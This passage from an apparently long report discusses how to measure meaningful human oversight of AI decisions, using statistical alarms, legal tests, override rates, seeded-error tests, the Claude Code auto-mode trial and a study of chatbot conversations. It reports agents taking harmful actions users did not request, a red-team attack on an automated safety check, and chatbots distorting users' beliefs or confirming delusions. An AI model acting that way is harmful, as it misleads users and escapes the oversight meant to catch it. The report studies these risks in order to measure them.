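| Lasting shift | Single-reading chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 months | 465 months |
| 1 point | 155 months | 38 months |
| 2 points | 44 months | 10 months |
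| 4 points | 6.3 months | 4.0 months |
| 6 points | 2.0 months | 2.6 months |

The CUSUM detects small shifts much faster and gives fewer false alarms, but it detects a collapse slightly more slowly. The chapter notes that people often run both charts together for this reason. It also describes how staff can check a correction made after an alarm by restarting the running total at half of h instead of zero. If the correction has failed and a shift of one standard deviation remains, the average wait for a new alarm drops from 10.4 observations to 6.35. A council that had just retrained its officers could use this to find out sooner whether the training had worked.

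A CUSUM cannot fully correct the weakness of a rolling baseline. If the council applied it to the gap from the previous twelve months, the alarm would sound in month 23 on expected values, ten months later than with the fixed 80%. If the decline were half as fast, the monthly gap would settle at 0.8 points, below the allowance, and the total would build up only by chance. With the fixed baseline, the slower decline would still set off the alarm in month 21.

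These alarms are separate from the council's 60% tripwire, which this decline would reach only in month 80. A statistical alarm is only evidence that something has changed, and it gives the council several years to look for the cause before the review is due.

### Aviation's moving alert levels

Some safety rules use recent data on purpose. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency for civil aviation. Its *Safety Management Manual* (2018) suggests how airlines, airports and regulators can set triggers for indicators such as accident rates, by adding one or two standard deviations to the average of the preceding period. A reading above the trigger may call for action. ICAO still offered this fourth edition on its guidance page in mid-2026. Belshaw (2026), in *Report of the ICAO Safety Management Panel (SMP)*, reported that the fifth edition was delayed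 but that work was under way to have it ready before November 2026. Much of the material on analysing data has moved into ICAO's *Safety Intelligence Manual*.

Alert levels use recent data because accident rates differ greatly between countries and airports, and some are much more erratic than others, so a universal threshold would trigger constantly in one place and never in another. ICAO's guidance *Alert levels calculation* says that an alert level should take account of the indicator's "own recent historical behaviour". In its worked example, the rates for 2012 to 2015 are 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the three alert levels for 2016 are 3.5, 4 and 4.5.

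Suppose the 2016 rate is 3.9, just under the second level. If the next calculation uses the latest four years, the average rises to 3.1 and the standard deviation to about 0.6, which moves the second level from 4 to 4.3. The bad year makes the next year's alarm harder to trigger because it raises both the average and the variability of the record. According to the manual, a volatile history usually produces a "more generous" trigger.

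The council's decline would be a little easier to detect with this method than with a baseline that moves every month, because the alert levels stay fixed for a whole year. For an indicator that should stay high, the three levels would be set below last year's average, by about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 points. The expected gap below that average would grow from 1.6 points in January to 4.4 in December, just past the second level, then return to 1.6 when the council calculated new levels the next January. Staff who responded to the first level would catch the decline every spring, but they would also respond to many false alarms, since chance alone puts about one reading in six beyond one standard deviation.

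As a second safeguard, the manual tells organisations to record their safety performance at the start and measure progress from that point. In its example, an organisation with 100 runway excursions (aircraft leaving the runway) per million movements in 2018 aims to halve the rate by 2022, with interim targets of 78, 64 and 55. These targets stay the same after a bad year. An organisation that followed all of this advice would have a moving trigger to detect sudden deterioration and a fixed baseline to detect slow decline.

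According to the manual, triggers were designed for purely technical systems, such as aircraft engines, that produce plenty of reliable numbers. It calls them "arguably less relevant" for systems in which people interact with the technology, because measurements of people are less dependable. Human oversight of AI is such a system, so the council should trust its 2-point noise figure less than an engineer would trust a similar figure for an engine.

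### Bank credit and its trend

Bank regulators use a more elaborate moving baseline. They want banks to build up a buffer of extra capital when lending grows dangerously fast, and to draw on it in a crisis. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) offers a common starting point for deciding how large the buffer should be. A country calculates its credit-to-GDP gap by dividing all credit to households and non-financial businesses by GDP, then subtracting the long-term trend of that ratio. The suggested buffer is zero when the gap is below 2 percentage points, rises in a straight line between 2 and 10 points, and stays at its maximum from there. The guidance illustrates this with a maximum of 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. If credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 144%, the gap is 6 points and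 the suggested buffer is 1.25%.

The committee measured from a trend because credit tends to grow faster than GDP as financial systems develop, and it did not want to treat that growth as a warning. It estimated the trend with the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard tool in economics that fits a smooth curve through the data. The filter gives more weight to recent observations, which the committee expected to help after abrupt changes in an economy. A higher value of a setting called lambda makes the curve stiffer. Economists usually choose 1,600 for business cycles in quarterly data, but the committee chose 400,000 so that the trend would bend only slowly during a credit boom. Each quarter's trend uses only the data available by then.

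The filter penalises bends in the trend curve but not its slope. If credit had risen in a straight line from 60% of GDP to 150% since the records began, the trend would match it exactly and the gap would always be zero. The method is therefore less sensitive to steady change than the twelve-month average, which still leaves a gap of 1.6 points in the council's case. Ignoring steady change may be reasonable for credit, if steady growth is mostly healthy. For human control, it would assume that steady change is harmless, which is what the measurement is supposed to help determine. Dynamic unfished biomass has a similar weakness in fisheries.

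Of the indicators the committee compared, including property prices, bank profits and credit growth, the credit-to-GDP gap gave the best warning of past banking crises. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, sorted criticisms of the gap into doubts about whether it suits the buffer's purpose, doubts about its warnings (especially in emerging economies), and practical measurement problems. They accepted that many of the criticisms had merit, but found that the gap remained a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. Wezel (2019), in *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, argued from a sample of EU countries that the gap does not always work best for covering banks' loan losses.

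The committee warned that the calculated trend captures turning points poorly, and that the ratio can rise in a recession merely because GDP has fallen. It therefore told regulators to use judgement and not to follow the guide mechanically. Some regulators have since reduced their dependence on early detection. A&O Shearman's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Publishes Report on Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2024) notes a report on "positive neutral" buffers, which banks hold in ordinary times, before any indicator looks worrying. Similarly, a council could have a second officer read a random sample of files whatever the charts show.

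### False alarms and delay

A fixed baseline also produces alarms for harmless changes. Suppose a new law lets small house extensions be approved with a simple checklist, so officers no longer need to read those files. The share of files they read in full drops from 80% to 72% and stays there. A rolling baseline adjusts to the change. The gap is 8 points in the first month, which sets off an alarm, and then shrinks to nothing over a year as the new readings enter the average. With a baseline fixed at 80%, the alarm would sound in about five months out of six indefinitely.

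Staff would soon learn to ignore it, and would then miss a slow decline from 72%. The council can prevent this by adding a second fixed baseline at 72% and recording the date and reason, while continuing to publish the comparison with 80%. Over a longer period, the indicator itself may become outdated. If applicants in 2035 submit 3,000 pages that an AI system wrote in an afternoon, reading every page may no longer be a sensible definition of diligence.

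Even with a perfectly chosen baseline, someone still has to decide where to set the alarm. If the council set it 6 points below 80%, it would get a false alarm about once in 62 years and, on expected values, would detect the decline in month 24. If it set the alarm 4 points below, it would detect the decline in month 16 but get a false alarm about every three years and eight months. One council might gladly accept that, but a national regulator watching 100 councils would go from one or two false alarms a year to about 27, and each would take up somebody's time.

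Statistics cannot settle this choice. NIST calls the usual risk of about two in a thousand "a purely arbitrary number" and says managers should set it according to the risk they are willing to take. Some missed changes are also unavoidable, because smaller shifts need more data to detect, with no upper limit. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of methods for detecting changes in data, concentrates on controlling false alarms for this reason, and because missing a very mild change usually matters less.

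That reasoning is sound for a small shift that stays small. It is weaker for gradual loss of control, where a mild change in one year is dangerous mainly because similar changes follow. A false alarm takes only a few days of checking, whereas with a late alarm the council may lose the staff who could still do the work without AI, and a slow response would add to the delay. This favours a fairly sensitive alarm with an easy first step, such as drawing a second sample of files before anyone calls a review.

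### Publishing both comparisons

Meteorologists use both a moving baseline and a fixed one. Forecasters describe a month as warm or wet by comparing it with a climate normal, which is a 30-year average. Under rules its congress endorsed in 2015, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) updates the standard normal every decade, using the latest 30 years ending in a year that ends in 0. But it keeps 1961–1990 as the reference period for long-term climate change.

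The two periods have different users. An electricity company estimating peak demand, or a farmer choosing a crop, needs to know what the weather is like now, and WMO's *Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate* warns that old normals could lead them to base decisions on outdated information. Someone measuring how far the climate has warmed needs a reference period that stays fixed. TEXMIN's *Change of reference period for climate data* reports that January 2021 was 0.43°C above the 1981–2010 average but only 0.24°C above the 1991–2020 average. Changing the reference period alone reduced the apparent excess by more than two-fifths.

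The council can put both comparisons in every monthly report. The office manager will mostly use the gap from the past year, which shows whether something has just gone wrong, such as a software update that hides half of each file. Councillors need the gap from 80%, and the report should show the CUSUM next to it.

Reading the two gaps together also helps distinguish a one-time change from a continuing decline. Suppose the fixed gap is 8 points. If the new law on house extensions caused it, the gap from the past year will have returned to about zero. If the decline is continuing, the gap from the past year will average about 1.6 points month after month, which is hard to see in one report but fairly clear over a year or two of reports.

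## Measuring meaningful human involvement in decisions

The town council has been tracking one number, the share of planning files that its officers read in full. That works for an office with one kind of case and one AI system. To compare offices, or to follow a whole ministry, analysts need an indicator that covers decisions of any kind. The obvious candidate is:

human decision share = decisions with meaningful human involvement ÷ all decisions

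Human involvement in a decision is meaningful if the person has the information, time, competence and authority to change the decision. Nominal involvement, such as a required signature, is recorded whether or not the person examines anything. Signatures are easy to count, so when organisations publish the share of decisions that involve a human, they will usually be reporting nominal involvement. Much of the work of measurement is finding out how far that share is from the share with meaningful involvement.

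### Legal tests of human involvement

Lawmakers have already had to decide when a person's involvement counts. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it.

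Because the rule contains the word "solely", an organization might easily avoid it by having an employee confirm whatever the computer produces. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender turned down a woman after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it refused to give details, citing trade secrecy, and added that its clients made the actual decisions.

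The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would escape Article 22, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The judges therefore looked at what banks usually did with a score and gave little weight to who formally took the decision. They set no percentage, so it remains unclear how often bank staff must depart from the scores before the decision counts as theirs.

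The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 but has since replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose section on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations now have more freedom to make such decisions, except with sensitive data such as health records, but they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

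The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, proposed five criteria in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
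- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks do not qualify, because the unchecked decisions had no human involvement. Designing the system or entering its data does not qualify either. The ICO consulted on the draft until 29 May 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO planned to finalise it that summer, and that a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, was not expected to take effect before 2027. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

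An analyst could turn the criteria into a checklist and apply it to a random sample of decisions. For each planning file, the council would check which documents the officer opened, whether the officer could have refused the application without asking a manager, and whether the officer reviewed the file before the applicant heard the result. A file that failed any of these checks would not count towards the human decision share, even if it was signed.

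The indicator cannot rely on the legal tests alone because they cover too little. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, objects in *Comments on UK ICO Draft Guidance on Automated Decision-Making* that the draft addresses "an extremely narrow area" of the subject. The tests cover even less of gradual loss of control, because data protection law concerns decisions about identifiable people. The housing ministry could hand over the drafting of its rent law and most of its budget to AI without making any decision that these tests cover.

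Legal definitions also change. UK ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. For the intelligence services, the Act already uses a weaker test, under which a decision is not "entirely automated" if the process includes "an opportunity" for a human to accept, reject or influence it, even if the human never uses that opportunity. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, proposed weakening Article 22, although EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the proposal. If an index followed the current law, its human decision share could rise after a change in regulations, with no change in how decisions were made. The council should write out its criteria in full in the baseline year and keep scoring by them, whatever the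 law later requires.

### The denominator problem

Suppose a council's officers make 1,000 planning decisions a year, all with meaningful involvement. The council then opens an AI service that tells residents whether a garden shed or a new fence needs permission, and the service makes 9,000 of these decisions in its first year. Officers still make their 1,000 decisions as carefully as before. The human decision share has fallen from 100% to 10%, though the AI service has displaced nobody.

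One remedy is to weight each decision by what is at stake:

weighted share = Σ(w × h) ÷ Σw

Here w is the weight of a decision, and h is 1 if a person was meaningfully involved and 0 otherwise. If a planning decision weighs 100 times as much as a shed decision, the weighted share is 100,000 ÷ 109,000, or 92%. If it weighs ten times as much, the share is 53%. The result therefore depends heavily on the weights, which have no natural unit. The council could base them on the money involved, the number of people affected, or how hard the decision is to reverse, and each would rank some cases differently. The best approach is probably to use a few broad bands, fix them before anyone has seen the results, and publish the share under at least two sets of weights.

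Another remedy is to track only the kinds of decision that existed in the baseline year. In the last column below, the AI system also takes over half of the planning decisions.

| | Baseline year | AI adds 9,000 small decisions | AI also takes over 500 planning decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| With meaningful human involvement | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Human decision share | 100% | 10% | 5% |
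| Weighted share (100 to 1) | 100% | 92% | 46% |
| Share of planning decisions only | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The unweighted share drops by 90 points when the officers lose none of their work, but by only 5 when they lose half of it, so a tripwire on that share would force a review in the wrong year.

The unweighted share still has some use. If the AI service is slightly stricter about fences than officers would have been, its decisions in 9,000 cases will change the look of the town in a way no official chose. A measure limited to the old kinds of decision would also miss a new kind that came to matter more, as well as an AI system that selects which designs an applicant sees before any officer is involved.

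*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, suggests combining AI adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with users, to distinguish uses of AI that empower people from those that disempower them.

Managers can also raise the share of human decisions without changing how anyone works. They can split one decision into ten approvals, or let one approval cover a batch of 500 cases and count each case as a human decision. The ICO reasonably holds that a machine makes no separate decision when it applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. But an agency that relabelled its routine automatic refusals as "rules" would shrink the denominator and raise its share. Publishing the raw counts with the percentage makes these changes easier to spot.

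### Content moderation in the European Union

The largest public record of automated decisions comes from the EU's Digital Services Act. When an online platform removes or restricts something a user has posted, it must explain why in a "statement of reasons", indicate whether it used automation, and send a copy of the statement to a public database. In September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 43% of decisions as fully automated, based on 3.80 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days.

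Each platform labels its own decisions, so the data does not show that people took part in the other 57%. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analysed all 630 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Pinterest marked 99% as partially automated, although its own transparency report described very high levels of full automation. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, although their reports also described extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, yet it handled practically all of them on the day the content was created, which the researchers consider implausible.

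These labels strongly affect the combined share of decisions counted as fully automated. TikTok's fully automated decisions alone number about 154 million, or 24% of the 630 million. Pinterest reports about 167 million partially automated decisions. If Pinterest relabelled them as fully automated, the combined share for the eight platforms would rise by 27 percentage points, even if no platform changed how it moderates content.

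The number of decisions is also unreliable. Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the platforms' own reports for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service. LinkedIn had 150,000 of these actions in the database and 4 million in its report, while YouTube, excluding advertisements, had 170,000 and 30 million. The total for all platforms also varies widely. Kamanda, in *The Hidden Patterns in 10 Billion Content Moderation Decisions*, counted over 10 billion decisions from 154 platforms in a different six-month period, more than two and a half times as many decisions from fewer than half as many platforms.

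So the 43% is a poor baseline for human control of online speech. A single platform's figure is more useful if the platform keeps the same labels. TikTok's 91%, for example, could then be compared with its figure a year later. Reversals are another kind of evidence. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. A reversal shows that the first decision could be changed, which a "partially automated" label does not, though a machine may have made the reversal too.

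### Override rates

An organisation that counts the decisions people review also needs to find out whether those reviews are meaningful. The easiest evidence to collect is the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that reviewers change or reject, because the software usually records it.

Spain's interior ministry runs VioGén, a system that scores the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner or former partner will be attacked again. Officers can change the score, which affects how much police protection she gets. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) reported, citing a 2014 source, that officers leave the score unchanged 95% of the time. Officials gave about the same figure a decade later in *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (The Star, 2024). In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether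 inmates will reoffend, and about a hundred "validators" check its results. An official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators and the algorithm agree "in 95% of cases, if not more" (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*).

Eticas takes the 95% as a sign that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and are handing their judgement over to the system. That may be true, but the figure alone is not enough to establish it. Suppose an AI system gives yes-or-no answers and is wrong 5% of the time. In one office, reviewers override every wrong answer and no others. In another, they override 5% of cases at random, so they correct 5% of the errors and reverse 5% of the correct answers. Both offices override 5% of cases, but the first ends up with no wrong decisions, while 9.5% of the second's decisions are wrong, almost twice the system's own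 error rate.

More overrides do not guarantee better oversight. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues) studied US federal officers who supervise people after a conviction and may override a risk score they think is wrong. The overrides moved people between risk categories but did not improve the predictions.

A low override rate may also mean that the system is good. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, found it about as accurate as human experts, more lenient than they are, and useful for making decisions consistent. It still makes many mistakes. According to an official report from 2014, it rated 77% of the inmates who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not as low risk. About 82% of its warnings were wrong, largely because most inmates do not reoffend. If 110 of 1,000 inmates go on to reoffend, these rates give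 about 85 correct warnings and 383 false ones. To do better, a validator would need information about the inmate that the tool's questions do not cover.

Eticas also cites a suggestion that Spanish officers question the VioGén score less when their workload rises. If this is right, it is better evidence of weak review than the 95% figure, because the score does not become more accurate on busy days. Override rates are more informative when analysts compare them across conditions that should not affect them, such as busy and quiet weeks, or Monday mornings and Friday afternoons.

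VioGén's errors can be very serious. Of 98 women whose killings a judicial review had examined, the system had scored 55 as being at negligible or low risk, according to a New York Times finding reported by The Star. Nobody can tell from that count how many of the 55 files held a warning that an officer with more time would have noticed. Finding out would require giving officers files in which the right answer is already known.

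### Time per case

Some reviews are too short to have been real. ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's system let them reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file.

A doctor was involved on paper in every one of those claims, so Cigna's nominal share for them would have been 100%. Cigna said it created the system to speed up approval of certain routine claims. That could be a good reason to automate approvals, but it doesn't explain what a doctor adds by spending 1.2 seconds on a refusal.

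Longer times are harder to interpret. A follow-up article republished by the doctors' campaign group PNHP described Cigna dashboards from early 2022 with a handling time of four minutes for a prior authorisation (advance approval of an expensive treatment). A former Cigna doctor recalled colleagues complaining that they could not do these cases well in four minutes. Others might need only two minutes for a simple request. Review time is therefore better for ruling out meaningful involvement than for confirming it. For example, an officer who reads 250 words a minute cannot have read all of a 5,000-word planning file in less than 20 minutes.

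The council should publish the share of reviews that fall below a minimum time instead of the average review time. An average of ten minutes could mean ten minutes on every file, or one minute on nine files and 91 on the tenth. The council should also expect officers to adapt once they know that the software is timing them, for example by leaving a file open while they do something else.

### Planting known errors

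In a seeded-error test, someone places known errors among real cases and counts how many the reviewers catch. This directly measures whether reviewers notice errors, which the override rate and the time per case only suggest. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* recommends the test for finding out whether people are "rubber-stamping" AI decisions.

Airport security has used a version of this, called threat image projection, for years. Software occasionally inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. The screener either flags the bag or lets it pass, then sees a message saying the threat was artificial. Supervisors can thus measure each screener's detection rate during ordinary shifts, without waiting for real threats.

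Planting errors among the decisions that officials review can reveal a decline in oversight that the review rate would miss. Suppose officials review 60% of an agency's AI decisions and catch 20% of the planted errors. If the reviewed cases are typical, only about 12% of decisions get an effective check (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12). If the system makes 500 wrong decisions a year, about 300 reach a reviewer, who catches 60, and the other 440 go through. If the reviewers then get tired or lose practice and their catch rate halves to 10%, they catch 30 errors and 470 go through. The effective share falls to 6%, but the agency can still truthfully report that people review 60% of its decisions.

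The agency would need to plant a fair number of errors to notice this. With 50 a year, a true catch rate of 20% could easily produce a measured rate between 10% and 30%. To distinguish 20% from 10% with reasonable confidence, the agency would need to plant about 200 errors each year, or roughly four a week.

The frequency of planted errors affects the share that reviewers catch. In a 2005 laboratory study in *Nature*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People search less carefully when they rarely find anything. Planting more errors may therefore keep reviewers alert, but the measured catch rate will then overstate how many errors they catch in an office where real errors are rare. An agency that plants one error in every 50 cases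 this year and one in every ten next year might record an improvement that comes entirely from the change in the test.

The test must also include correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error and still be useless. The council should report how many correct recommendations its officers reject alongside how many incorrect ones they catch. It must withdraw each planted case before it affects a real applicant.

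A commenter on the same post points out that such tests favour failures that are easy to anticipate and stage. They can also miss failures in the institution around the reviewer. A reviewer may see an error and keep quiet for fear of being held liable, or report it to a manager who takes three months to respond. If a reviewer catches 90% of errors but only a tenth of those objections are upheld, only 9% of errors are stopped. The council should therefore run some planted errors through the whole process to see whether an objection changes the decision in time.

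### The Claude Code trial

In 2026, Anthropic ran a large seeded-error test on people supervising an AI agent. Its coding agent, Claude Code, writes and runs programs on a user's computer and normally asked permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company then built auto mode, an alternative in which an automated check examines each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's environment.

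In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Like the 95% in Spain, this rate may be appropriate, since most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

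The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

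The top right cell matters most for anyone who wants to keep a person in the process as a second line of defence. People caught about one in twenty of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed. Adding human review would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, an improvement of about half a percentage point.

Several caveats apply, though none makes 13.6% look like adequate supervision. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if users interrupt it less. The testers had less to lose from a bad command than programmers working on their own files. A full comparison of the two checks would also require knowing how often each blocked a safe command. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto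 mode. Users had chosen their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The 97% approval rate also covers only the prompts that users still saw, so it excludes commands that ran without one. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

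### Where automated checks do better

On this evidence, Claude Code would have been less safe with a person approving each command than with the automated check. If an agency found the same pattern in its own tests, it would have a good case for letting software screen routine actions. Requiring human approval just to keep up the share of decisions made by humans would then do harm.

It could then use people where they do better, such as in reviewing plans. The users who approved 97% of permission prompts rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. A plan comes up less often than a command, and the user generally has an opinion about it. Suppose a session contains one plan and 100 commands. If the user stops approving commands and reads the plan properly, the nominal share falls from 100% to 1%, but the user may well have more control than before. The weighted share would reflect this only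 if plans had a much larger weight than commands, which is another reason to set the weights by consequence and record why.

Automated checks also have weaknesses. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, to attack auto mode with synthetic examples. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The check and the agent also come from the same company, so they may share blind spots. An agency that relies on the check needs to keep testing it with planted errors, as it would test people.

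An agency can make fewer errors while people lose control over its decisions. If software catches nearly every error for five years, staff lose the practice they would need to take over from it, and fewer people can judge whether its standards are still the ones they would choose. A single score would hide this loss, so analysts should report the share of errors caught, whether by people or software, separately from the share of decisions that people could have changed.

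### Oversight that makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows them. Green surveyed 41 policies and compared what they expect of people with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and correcting for its biases. The policies therefore give governments a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty system because an official will check it, then blame the official if something goes wrong.

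According to AlgorithmWatch, an inmate would find it very difficult to appeal against a result from the RisCanvi algorithm, because judges regard the prison administration as the decision-maker. Alejandro Huergo, a law professor, told the organisation that Article 22 has "a big hole" for such cases. The SCHUFA judgment may fill part of it, because its test is how strongly the decision depends on the score. Eticas pointed out that a 2015 Spanish law required controls such as audits only for fully automated systems. This excluded VioGén because officers could change its score, although they left it unchanged 95% of the time.

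Publishing a human decision share could have the same effect. A minister could answer critics by announcing that people approve 100% of benefit refusals, and the figure would be more persuasive because it comes from an official index. This is a serious objection to the nominal share, but a weaker one if the share is published with a catch rate, since nobody would be reassured to learn that people approve every refusal and catch one error in eight.

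Green proposes that before an agency adopts a system, it should have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, show evidence that its proposed human oversight works, and submit both to public review. This would be slow, and an agency might abandon a useful tool because it could not afford the trial. Officials also do things for people that a seeded-error test does not measure, such as listening to a tenant who is about to lose a home. But the council needs most of the evidence Green asks for to set its baseline anyway. If it plants errors in its planning files before the AI system arrives and again afterwards, it will know whether its officers ever provided the safeguard it had promised.

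## What data on AI use and AI development already show

The town council is invented, but some real organisations have begun to collect the kind of figures it would need. The most detailed figures cover chatbot users, programmers and the staff of AI companies, whose software already records what they do. Many come from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and so has a commercial interest in the results.

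### Chatbots and their users' judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might persuade this person that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into thinking economic needs should come first. Or the person might care about the forest and understand it correctly, but lack time and let the chatbot draft a public comment that misstates their position.

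Losing a skill does not count by itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off under this definition. The definition also does not cover how much influence a person has, since someone can think clearly and act on their own values but still have no say over their government. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link to gradual disempowerment through work. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the people in those teams mostly defer to the AI, more of the economy's output will reflect values that nobody chose.

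A conversation rarely reveals what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. A chatbot that confirms a user's delusion about a government plot would be a severe case. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient test, because random guesses would be that close about 62% of the time if the human ratings were spread evenly across the four levels.

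Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of a mental health crisis. The researchers treat this vulnerability as a risk factor, not as disempowerment. Rates varied widely by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software.

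Even at these low rates, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message the chatbot wrote. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

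### A rise with several possible causes

Sharma and colleagues could not measure a trend from one week of data, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so they used over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

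The rates rose partly because people used Claude more for personal subjects, where rates are higher, but rates also rose within those subjects. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, and a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump. Users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

The rise may also reflect a change in who leaves ratings or what they complain about. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, including 500 complaints about wrong answers and 20 conversations with potential for disempowerment. A better model then cuts the complaints to 100. The same 20 conversations now make up 3.3% of 600 ratings instead of 2% of 1,000. The researchers could not separate these causes, so the rise is a good reason to keep measuring but weak evidence that chatbot users in general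 are losing their independence.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, even when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. They were less pleased when they had acted on the advice, often because they regretted doing so. User satisfaction would therefore be a poor indicator of human control, because it could rise while users' judgement got worse. It could also be a poor guide for training. In a test, a preference model, which companies use to steer a chatbot towards answers people like, neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

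The December 2025 figures could serve as a baseline, since the researchers published their rating instructions and other companies could apply them to their own chatbots. But a later study would probably use a newer model as the rater, and a stricter rater would produce higher figures even if the conversations had not changed. Anthropic could check for this by having both models rate the same conversations, which would require keeping either a sample of the old conversations, with users' permission, or access to the old model.

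### Longer runs and more interruptions

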